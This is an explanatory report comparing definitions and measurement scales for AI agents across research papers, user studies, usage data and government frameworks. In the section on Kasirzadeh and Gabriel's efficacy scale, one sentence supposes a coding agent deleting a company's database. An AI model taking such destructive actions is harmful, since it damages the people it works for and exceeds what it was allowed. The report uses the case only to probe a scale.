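*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documented 67 systems as of the end of 2024. The researchers looked for systems that could achieve a goal without precise instructions, affect the world with little human mediation, act as if pursuing an objective, and plan over many steps. A system had to have meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which could hold a conversation and search the web, but they set no minimum number of tool calls. This requirement excluded many customer-service products that their developers described as "agentic".

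A comparison with an existing product is easy to understand, but it becomes outdated when the product changes. ChatGPT later gained more tools and is listed in the second Index. Casper and colleagues also excluded IBM's watsonx for having too little agency, while Staufer and colleagues included it. The difference could come from changes in the products, the new criteria, or both.

The number of systems fell from 67 to 30 because Staufer and colleagues chose to study fewer products in more depth, not because there were fewer agents. The first Index included 18 academic projects, 16 of which had released their code, while the second focused on prominent commercial products. Both found little public information about safety. In the first, 13 of the 67 systems had a public safety policy, five had published internal safety evaluations and six had published external ones. Comparing the two Indexes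 cannot show whether disclosure improved over the following year, because the researchers asked different questions about different sets of products.

### Products that change with a setting

A single product can behave like a chatbot at one moment and an agent the next. Staufer and colleagues say Claude Code is most like a simple chatbot in "plan mode". With automatic approval on, it can take several steps with different tools without asking the user. ChatGPT Agent can answer a question or act on websites from the same chat window. Staufer and colleagues note that its users may not expect a particular request to have real-world consequences.

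Giving a chat-only model a payment tool changes what it can do, and could turn it from a chatbot into an agent by either company's definition. Turning on automatic approval in a coding system only removes the user's chance to refuse commands that the model was already choosing. The system was an agent before and after that change by Anthropic's 2026 wording, but by the 2025 wording, which mentions minimum human input, it may have become one only when the user changed the setting.

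The person affected by an agent's actions may not be the one who decides whether they need approval. When a business sets up an agent in HubSpot Breeze, an enterprise product, actions require approval by default. But an agent that starts automatically, such as when a record changes, can run in the background without approval. An employee whose record it edits might never know which settings the business chose.

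A product can therefore need more than one description. A buyer assessing the worst that could happen should look at the most capable setting, as Staufer and colleagues did when they assessed platforms for building agents. A researcher studying ordinary use needs to know which settings people choose. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied millions of interactions to find out how much autonomy people grant its systems, and reported that Claude Code was working autonomously for longer.

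### What users expect an agent to do

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, compared what companies promise with what happens when people try to use the products. They first reviewed 102 products sold as AI agents and sorted the advertised uses into three overlapping groups: operating other software, creating things such as slides or websites, and researching or recommending. They recorded marketing claims without requiring products to meet a technical definition, and noted that some might not fully have any of the properties that researchers associate with agents.

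They then watched 31 people use two systems that did have those properties, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Each participant attempted two of three tasks while explaining their thinking aloud: planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. Most had often used chatbots, but none had used an agent before.

Participants generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had kept simple, but many didn't know what would happen after they pressed enter. Shome and colleagues call this uncertainty "prompt gambling". Some participants typed only the first step because they expected to control the sequence themselves, giving one instruction at a time as they would with a chatbot. The system instead treated that step as the whole task and controlled the sequence itself. Others wrote long, detailed prompts to keep the system from doing something they didn't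 want.

Participants also misunderstood when they were supposed to act. Operator sometimes prompted them to take over the browser to sign in to Google Slides. Some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves, and one complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Fourteen of the 31 encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the system as a suspected bot. Operator often froze without an error message, so many users did not notice that it had failed.

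Even so, participants liked the products. Their average scores on a standard usability questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, ranged from about 70 to 91 across tasks and systems. Shome and colleagues suggest that novelty may explain some of the enthusiasm, and expect the problems to matter more in longer or higher-stakes work.

Lassiter and Bent cite this study as evidence that unclear definitions affect what users expect and how much they trust a system. The study shows a mismatch between expectations and behaviour, but it did not test whether a clearer definition would reduce it. Both systems met all of the company definitions of an agent, and people still misjudged them. Participants could not have learned from a label whether Operator would stop after the first step or why it asked them to sign in. A preview of the planned steps, or the pause button one participant asked for, might have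 helped more.

The study also had no comparison group using a chatbot, and people already struggle to write good prompts for chatbots, so Shome and colleagues do not claim that agents created these problems. They argue that the same misunderstanding can have worse consequences with an agent. A vague request that may waste one reply from a chatbot can lead an agent to take a long series of actions, some of them irreversible, before the user realises anything is wrong.

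## How can degrees of agency be described and measured?

A system in which a model picks one of three fixed branches is hard to classify as either an agent or a workflow. Since 2023, several research groups have proposed scales that avoid this choice by rating a system on multiple properties. These scales can distinguish a system that plans well but needs constant approval from one that runs alone but can do very little. The groups disagree about which properties to include.

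### The first scales

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They named four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a person in between;
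- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if it had a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the future.

Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the document. A more agentic system would need only the topic. Casper and colleagues later used these four characteristics to choose systems for the first AI Agent Index.

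Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues call these robots autonomous but say they lack agency.

In the same year, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, introduced the word "agenticness" for a system's degree of agency. They define it as how far a system "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments" with little direct supervision, and divide it into four components:

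- goal complexity: a system that answers questions about programming and law has more of it than one that only labels a text as belonging to one field or the other;
- environmental complexity: a program that plays any board game expertly has more of it than one that plays only chess;
- adaptability: a human customer-service worker can handle an unprecedented request better than a rule-based system can;
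- independent execution: a car that can drive itself in certain circumstances has more of it than a car that always needs a driver.

Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is conceptually distinct from generality and from performance on a given task. But their definition makes agenticness hard to separate from generality, because goal complexity partly depends on how wide a range of goals the system can achieve.

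### Four dimensions with six levels each

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel developed the most detailed of these scales in 2025. They compared seven definitions of an agent and drew four dimensions from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. In August 2026, *Nature* published a version with the same four dimensions, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*.

In their 2025 paper, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade each dimension from 0 to 5. They adapted the autonomy levels from the car industry's scale for self-driving.

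| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Pursues no goal | Cannot perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task, with everything else under direct oversight | Pursues a single goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
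| 3 | Does most tasks alone, but needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them difficult | Works in most domains of human thought |
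| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Can also generate its own goals and interpret vague ones | Can do every human cognitive task |

Efficacy is a system's ability to perceive and affect its environment. Its level depends on how much the system can change and what kind of environment it acts in. The system may be able to change nothing, a little ("constrained"), a substantial amount ("intermediate") or almost everything ("comprehensive"). A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the real world only through people who interpret or act on its output. In a physical environment, it acts on real objects directly. A system that only observes scores 0 in any environment. A constrained system in a simulated environment scores 1. Each step up in impact adds 1, as does each step from simulated to mediated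 to physical, so comprehensive control of a physical environment scores 5.

The scale's environment categories do not clearly cover direct action on live computer systems. A coding system that deletes a company's database is not in a simulation, does not need a person to carry out its decision, and does not handle physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify a similar case, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, as acting mainly in a mediated environment, while noting that it can affect the world more directly through calls to other software. Many agents now work mostly through such calls, so the scale would be easier to apply if it had a separate category for this kind of action.

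They used the levels to draw up "agentic profiles" of four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5 as a chat-only system; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; and a Waymo self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

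AlphaGo scores 3 for autonomy because it chooses its moves without supervision, although people start and end the games. It scores only 1 for efficacy because it can't change anything outside a game, and 2 for goal complexity because its only aim is to win, which takes a long sequence of actions. The Waymo car balances safety, speed and comfort on real roads, where it can't undo its mistakes, but it can only drive.

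Some scores are debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for goal complexity, which means that it can break a goal into subgoals, but they also say that it lacks the reasoning to do this when a request is complex enough. A stricter judge might give it a 2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that researchers still need to find and validate ways of measuring each dimension.

One candidate for measuring efficacy is "empowerment", an existing measure of how far a system's possible actions can influence what it senses later. Franklin and Graesser similarly require an agent's actions to affect its later input, but empowerment quantifies that influence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest a scale from 0 to 1, divided at 0.33 and 0.67 into constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact. Empowerment doesn't measure whether the changes matter to anyone, so it can't replace a judgement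 about the environment.

A system's profile can also change while its underlying model stays the same. Adding tools can raise its efficacy, and adding memory can raise its goal complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment.

### Can a profile become a single score?

Adding up the levels gives 7 for AlphaGo, 10 for ChatGPT-3.5, 13 for Claude and 14 for the Waymo car. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not publish totals, and the order depends on how much weight each dimension gets. If generality counts double, Claude and the Waymo car tie at 16. If it counts triple, Claude leads 19 to 18. The levels are ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, and a step in autonomy may not equal one in generality.

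The efficacy level already has this problem because it adds steps in impact to steps in environment. A program with almost full control of a simulated world and a robot with a few simple actions in a real building both score 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present these levels as rough guides and say the relative weights may need adjusting for particular uses.

Some comparisons don't depend on how the dimensions are weighted. Claude scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension and higher on three, so it has the higher degree of agency under any weighting that counts every dimension. Claude and the Waymo car each outrank AlphaGo under any such weighting too. For the other three pairs, the order depends on the weights. For example, the car has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but less generality.

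A total would also hide the information that makes a profile useful, because two systems with the same total could need quite different precautions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link autonomy to how closely people should monitor a system, efficacy to how strong its safety measures should be, goal complexity to how hard it is to check that the system is doing what people want, and generality to whether rules for one sector are enough.

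Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, plot a system's characteristics on a radar chart instead of adding them up. They use characteristics close to those of Shavit and colleagues, and argue that environmental complexity and adaptability most affect whether a system stays reliable in operation. Someone monitoring reliability would therefore weight the characteristics differently from someone deciding how much human oversight a system needs.

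A single score could still help an organisation decide which of a thousand systems to inspect first. Its weights would need to reflect the harm the organisation is worried about, rather than a general idea of agency. The organisation could instead set a minimum on each dimension, as Staufer and colleagues did for the 2025 AI Agent Index. This avoids weights but reduces the scales to a threshold again.

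### Bent's case against the word "agent"

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that "agent" now covers such different things that the word obstructs research. Bent compares two papers from the same AI conference, both with "agents" in their titles. In one, several language models work together on medical decisions. In the other, systems trained by reinforcement learning play hide and seek and hunt for treasure. Competing benchmarks test whichever aspects of agents their creators had in mind, so their results are hard to compare. Bent also worries that policymakers will adopt incomplete or outdated definitions.

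Bent would keep the word "agent" but set three minimum requirements for it. An agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning that adapts to circumstances, and keep a representation of the environment that persists between interactions. Simple chatbots and basic classifiers don't meet these requirements. A language model with tools may meet them, depending on how its developers have connected it and whether it keeps track of what it has done.

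A system that passes is then graded as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Temporal coherence means keeping track of events and remaining consistent over time. A smart home that remembers recent temperature preferences is at the threshold level. A research system at the advanced level could recall an approach that failed months ago and combine it with a newer method. Bent gives an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner a threshold grade for environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour. It gets an intermediate grade for temporal coherence, because it stores maps and its cleaning history, and for autonomy, because it can return to its charger when its battery is low.

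Bent is inconsistent about learning. Bent treats the vacuum cleaner as an agent while saying that it cannot improve through experience, but excludes static expert systems, which reason from hand-written rules, partly because they do not learn. This reason for excluding them does not follow from the framework, because its three minimum requirements do not mention learning.

Bent considers the objection that a stricter definition would exclude valuable research, and replies that the five dimensions preserve flexibility while adding precision. Bent also considers the objection that nobody can impose new terms on a whole field, and replies that researchers can adopt the framework wherever they find it useful. The examples show that usage varies, but not how often this has misled a specialist or prevented someone from repeating a study. A reader can usually tell from the first page whether a paper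 concerns language models or game-playing systems. The case for a stricter definition is stronger in benchmarks and policy, where people compare results or apply rules without reading each paper closely.

Lassiter and Bent kept the five dimensions in 2026 and collected existing ways to measure them. One example is a score for navigation, which gives credit for reaching a destination by a short route:

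SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ · *ℓ*ᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, *ℓ*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of trials, *S*ᵢ is 1 if the system succeeds in trial *i* and 0 if it fails, *ℓ*ᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and *p*ᵢ is the distance the system actually travelled. A robot that succeeds but travels 20 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.5 for that trial. Another measure, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities to use one.

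These measures make results easier to compare, but they mostly show how well a system performs a task, which differs from degree of agency as Shavit and colleagues define it. A robot that takes efficient routes isn't necessarily more of an agent than one that wanders before arriving.

### Where the scales disagree

The table matches the most similar parts of the scales. The matches are approximate, because the researchers divide the properties in different places.

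| Property | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent; Lassiter and Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without people | Directness of impact | Independent execution | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Pursuing goals | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal complexity | Goal-directed behaviour |
| Dealing with an environment | Partly directness of impact | Environmental complexity | Efficacy | Environmental interaction |
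| Acting over time | Long-term planning | Part of environmental complexity | Part of goal complexity | Temporal coherence |
| Learning or adapting | Not included | Adaptability | No separate dimension | Learning and adaptation |
| Working across domains | Not included | Part of goal and environmental complexity | Generality | No separate dimension |

Measures with similar names can assess different properties. Suppose a chess program learns to play every board game. Its environmental complexity, as Shavit and colleagues define it, increases because the program can succeed in more situations, but its efficacy, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it, stays the same because the program still affects only games. The researchers disagree more clearly about the factory robot. Chan and colleagues say it has no agency, while Bent uses an arm that picks up known parts as an example of threshold-level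 agenticness. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, even a constrained robot scores 3 for efficacy because it acts on physical objects.

Learning matters most to Bent, for whom even the threshold level involves updating the system's parameters. Shavit and colleagues require only that a system respond well to new circumstances, which a language model can do within one conversation without changing its parameters. Bent would count much of that ability as autonomy, which for Bent includes recovering from unexpected errors. If agency required lasting learning, it would exclude many capable systems whose developers stop updating the model's parameters before release. Recording learning separately is more useful, because a system that changes after testing may no longer behave as it did in the test.

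Generality is also a doubtful condition for agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call it one of four core properties, but concede that not every definition they surveyed explicitly includes it. A Waymo car can do little besides drive, but that doesn't make it less of an agent on the road. Its low generality is mainly useful to a regulator as a sign that road traffic rules may cover most of what it does.

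### Five roles for the user

Autonomy appears in most of these scales, and some researchers measure it alone. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), such scales go back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and their five levels describe the user's role.

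To show that the levels do not depend on an agent's ability, the paper describes a hypothetical agent with the same model, tools and computer at every level. The user always asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level and user's role | How the work proceeds | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans the research, while the agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code | Direct everything |
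| 2. Collaborator | They share the planning, then the agent reads reports while the user analyses data | Edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, asking which areas to explore further | Comment, pause the work and request changes |
| 4. Approver | The agent chooses the data and the form of the report, stopping for a password or a confirmation | Approve or reject certain actions |
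| 5. Observer | The agent produces the whole report, with its own analysis and charts | Read the activity log or switch the agent off |

A user in this scheme can be another AI system, so an agent at level 1 may be acting on instructions from a second agent, with no person involved. Using the levels to measure human control therefore requires tracing the chain of instructions back to a person.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they treat as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. A program that does calculations in the background all day, with a calculator as its only tool, has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that often stops for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels and calls for stricter controls at higher levels, but the calculator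 program can do little harm even at level 5. Autonomy levels are a better guide to risk when combined with a measure of what the system can affect.

### Is autonomy a property or a choice?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe autonomy as a capacity of the system, while Feng and colleagues describe it as a decision by the developer, who can make even a very capable agent ask before every action. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) assigns a level of autonomy to a particular arrangement of people and software. The same system can have different levels for different tasks, depending on whether it has the authority to carry out a task, divide it into parts, start it or change how the work is shared.

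These views are compatible if a system's permissions count as part of the system. Autonomy is then a property of the system as configured, and that configuration is partly a choice. An assessor should record both how much the system could do without help and how much its operators allow.

A company can choose to let a weak system work alone, but that won't make it finish the job. An agent's assigned level may also differ from how it is used in practice. Feng and colleagues worry that users at level 4 will approve requests without reading them. In one of their examples, a level 5 agent can earn money alone, while a level 4 agent needs a simple approval first. A safety test of what each can do alone would rate the level 4 agent as safer, but the risks are similar if the user always approves.

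Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to measure autonomy:

1. The tester sets a success threshold and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help.
2. If the agent reaches the threshold, it counts as level 5.
3. If not, the tester repeats the tasks with approvals (level 4), then consultation (level 3), and so on.
4. The agent's level is the one with the least help at which it reaches the threshold.

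This procedure mixes autonomy with capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate. An agent designed to run without user involvement is at level 5 by their definition, but if it is bad at the tasks, it fails the first round and gets a lower level. Easier tasks or a lower threshold could also raise an agent's level without a change in its design. The test can show how much help an agent needs. To learn how much user involvement the developers intended, a tester would have to record when the agent stops and asks the user, whether or not it succeeds.

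### Task length and running time

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The model itself may need much less or more time.

Task length measures capability because it shows how difficult a task the model can manage. METR's tests involve no human interaction, so only the difficulty varies, not the amount of help. Autonomy can change while capability stays the same, as when a user turns off approvals. A thermostat can run for years without help, but its task is trivial. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest task length as a rough measure of goal complexity, which fits better than treating it as a measure of autonomy.

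Capability still affects how much autonomy makes sense, since people have little reason to leave a system alone with work it can't do. But a 50% success rate is too low for many jobs, so a five-hour result at that rate does not show that people can safely leave the model alone with five hours of work.

In its 2026 study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic measured turn length, or how long Claude works before it stops. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median barely changed, staying at about 45 seconds, so the increase in unattended work was limited to a very small share of turns.

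The longest turns grew steadily longer, with no jump when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, a gap it called a "deployment overhang". Users might also have learned to set larger tasks, or started running programs that take longer to finish. Running time alone can't show how much each of these contributed, and a faster model could do more work in a shorter turn. The figures also cover only interactive sessions with one company's product, so they are weak evidence about agents that businesses run in the background.

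Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Across all users, new ones let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Many seem to have stopped approving each action and started watching for problems instead, so a count of approvals alone would overstate how much control they had given up.

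## What do governments and standards bodies count as an agent?

Official definitions of an AI agent are mostly short and broad. They set a threshold for what counts as an agent, whereas researchers have proposed scales. Governments disagree more about the term "agentic AI". Some use it for any system that pursues a goal with little help, while others use it only for several agents working together. A rule on agentic AI would therefore cover different systems depending on which meaning its drafters intended.

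### The OECD's comparison of definitions

*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), an OECD working paper, compares existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI, identifies the features they mention most often, and matches these to the parts of the OECD's definition of an AI system. According to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, the paper covers 18 sources. All 18 mentioned objectives and outputs (an agent's outputs are usually actions). Most mentioned autonomy, many mentioned adaptiveness and influence on the environment, and only four mentioned data or input.

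This method shows what people mention when they define an agent, which is not always what an agent needs. No agent can respond to its surroundings without input, so the count for input is probably low because most writers took it for granted.

The OECD defines an AI agent as a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them somewhat autonomously. It uses tools when needed to reach particular goals, and adjusts when its inputs or circumstances change. Agentic AI, by contrast, "generally refers to systems composed of multiple co-ordinated AI agents". These systems break down tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives over long periods. They are designed for less predictable environments and minimal human supervision.

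The paper also separates autonomy from agency. As PPC Land reports, autonomy means acting without direct human involvement, while agency involves forming goals independently, reasoning about the long term and adapting a strategy. A thermostat can have the first without the second. The paper then describes four levels of autonomy in taking action:

- no-action: the system makes recommendations, and a person decides whether to act;
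- low-action: the system proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves;
- medium-action: the system acts unless a person steps in to stop it;
- high-action: the system acts with no human involvement.

These terms are awkward to use together because a system can have a great deal of agency without counting as agentic AI. A single system that set its own goals and planned for months generally wouldn't count, but several agents with much less agency might if they divided a long and complex task among themselves.

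### Two meanings of "agentic"

Researchers used "agentic" to mean having a high degree of agency before the OECD gave the word a different meaning. Chan and colleagues wrote about "increasingly agentic" systems in 2023, and Shavit and colleagues measured "agenticness" without requiring more than one agent. Some governments also use the word this way. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of eleven official and commercial frameworks, quotes July 2025 guidance from New Zealand's business ministry. The guidance, which also doesn't require more than one agent, defines agentic AI as a system that can "autonomously perform tasks" for a person or for other software, planning its own steps and using whatever tools it has.

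The multi-agent meaning appears in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper by Sapkota and colleagues. Inria's *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy paper from the French national institute for digital research, quotes its claim that agentic AI differs from AI agents in its "multi-agent collaboration, dynamic task decomposition, persistent memory, and coordinated autonomy". The OECD's wording also combines collaboration, division of tasks and long periods of work. The resemblance suggests a common idea but doesn't prove that the OECD took it from Sapkota and colleagues.

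Even their paper uses the term in more than one way. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article from the French data protection authority's research lab, quotes another passage from that paper, which describes agentic AI as an approach that gives AI agents the ability to analyse their situation, learn continuously and show "emerging levels of autonomy". This passage concerns how capable and independent the agents are, and doesn't mention how many there are.

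Researchers had studied multi-agent systems for decades before anyone called them agentic AI. Darous gives the example of a traffic simulation in which each car follows its own rules for speed and safe distance, with no central coordinator. In the newer systems, a language model often assigns work to the other agents.

Several European bodies use "agentic AI" to mean a system of multiple agents. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an AI agent as a single system and agentic AI as the coordination of several. A 2025 European Commission report on the European agentic AI landscape defines agentic AI as "a multi-agent system in which each agent performs a specific subtask". The Commission is more cautious in its online FAQ answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, where it says only that people "sometimes" use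 "agentic AI" for more sophisticated configurations of several agents, and that the term's relationship to "AI agent" is still evolving.

Not all definitions of agentic AI require multiple agents. Inria quotes four definitions and concludes that all of them emphasise multi-agent collaboration, but two of the four do not mention multiple agents. The same paper later lists coordination between agents as a feature of "more advanced configurations". Darous concludes that institutions generally agree on the multi-agent meaning, but two of the bodies in that comparison do not require it. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office says that connecting a language model to tools creates what the industry calls agentic AI, and a French advisory council on AI and digital technology uses one definition for both "AI agent" and "agentic AI".

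Systems with several agents are worth distinguishing by name because, as Inria points out, errors can spread from one agent to another and it becomes harder to establish which one caused a failure. The term "multi-agent system" already makes this distinction without implying that a single agent is less capable of acting. Osmond and Jego argue that a single model running in a loop is highly agentic if it can change a live database, while several models that only exchange messages may have little effect on the world.

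### Wording from ISO, Singapore and Australia

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defined an AI agent in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, in their standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*. oneM2M's *Agentic AI*, a technical specification for connected devices, reports that the standard defines an AI agent as an automated entity that responds to what it senses around it and "takes actions to achieve its goals". The definition doesn't require a language model, tools or a user. A thermostat qualifies if keeping a room at the set temperature counts as its goal, so the wording is close to Russell and Norvig's. Like most international standards, ISO/IEC 22989 has no legal force unless a law or contract adopts it.

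Singapore wrote its definition for organisations that deploy agents. It appears in the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government launched on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes the framework's definition of agentic AI, which covers systems that use AI agents and "can plan across multiple steps" towards set objectives. The framework acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is and instead lists common features, mainly some independence in planning and acting over several steps towards a user's goal. The definition uses the plural "AI agents", but nothing else in it suggests that a system must have more than one.

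The framework can use a loose definition because little depends on whether a system counts as an agent. Compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The advice also depends on features other than the label. IMDA, the Singaporean authority that developed the framework, links an agent's risk to the range of actions it can take, whether people can reverse them, and how autonomous it is. An agent that can make payments therefore needs more care than one that only searches the web.

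In undated guidance for government, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls an AI agent a component and agentic AI a "system pattern". The main difference is that agentic AI adds a layer of software that coordinates "one or more agents", controls their use of tools and includes human oversight. A system with only one agent can therefore count as agentic AI.

### How the EU AI Act covers agents

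The EU's AI Act, a regulation of June 2024, does not define an AI agent. It covers agents through its definition of an AI system, which closely follows the OECD's. The European Commission explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks, and usually has an interface, which the Act counts as a component of a system. The model and interface together form an AI system, so the rules for AI systems apply to the agent, and the rules for general-purpose models apply to the model inside it.

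It was disputed whether this reasoning covers every agent. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the Act's definition might not capture the autonomous actions of agents. In April 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, replied that the rules cover agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*. In its online answer, the Commission states more firmly that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The law firm ECIJA described that answer as a recent update in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (12 May 2026).

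Lagodinsky's worry seems weak given the text of the definition, which includes systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent's tool call is such an output. However, the Commission has given only its interpretation, and it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

The duties depend on what an agent does. The Act prohibits harmful manipulation by any AI system. Since 2 August 2026, its transparency rules have applied to agents meant to interact with people or generate content. High-risk agents will face further requirements from December 2027 or August 2028. Autonomy matters more directly for the underlying model. Its level of autonomy and use of tools can lead the Commission to designate it as a model with "systemic risk", which brings additional obligations.

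Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations as of 31 March 2026. Their survey discusses Singapore's 2020 framework but not its 2026 one, and the OECD's general definition of an AI system but not the OECD's February paper. Neither newer document is binding, so these omissions don't undermine the finding. Darous reported on 28 August that there was still no universally accepted definition. A national or state law could still define the term for its own purposes, and neither survey covered every jurisdiction.

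### How wording changes what a rule covers

The table applies the official wordings to two versions of the expense-claim system. In the first, a single language model runs in a loop until it has dealt with the claim, using tools that let it email staff and make payments. The second divides the same work among five coordinated agents: one plans, one reads receipts, one checks bookings, one writes emails and one pays. Both versions have the same access to the company's bank account.

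| Wording | Date | Single model | Five coordinated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, "AI agent" | July 2022 | Yes | Yes, at least for the separate agents |
| EU AI Act, "AI system" | June 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| New Zealand, "agentic AI" | July 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Commission landscape report, "agentic AI" | 2025 | No, because it is one agent | Yes |
| Singapore, "agentic AI" | January 2026 | Probably, despite the plural "agents" | Yes |
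| OECD, "AI agent" | February 2026 | Yes | Yes, at least for the separate agents |
| OECD, "agentic AI" | February 2026 | Generally no, because it is one agent and stops after each claim | Probably, if the work lasts long enough |
| Australia, "agentic AI" | Undated | Yes, if it has the coordinating layer | Yes |

Suppose a regulator required a payment limit and a record of every action for any system that fits the OECD's account of agentic AI. The five agents would probably have to comply, but the single model would not, even though it could pay out the same money by mistake. A company might avoid the rule by merging the agents, which might take little more than rewriting their instructions if all five are the same model.

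Requiring an agent to learn can also change which systems a definition covers. The New South Wales government's October 2025 guidance defines an AI agent as software that, among other things, "adapts continuously through learning". Osmond and Jego object that most deployed agents use a model whose parameters no longer change. Agents often appear to learn because the scaffold saves text and adds it to a later input. The definition excludes most current agents if learning means changing the parameters. If saving text counts, it includes many of them, but still not an expense system that keeps nothing from one claim to the next.

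### Do general rules close the gap?

Osmond and Jego argue that the narrow meaning of agentic AI creates a "safe harbour" for single-model agents, which lets companies avoid duties. These agents already have what they see as the real sources of risk, a repeating loop and access to tools. Osmond and Jego want rules to address the features that determine what an agent can do, such as permissions, sandboxing and the code that runs the loop.

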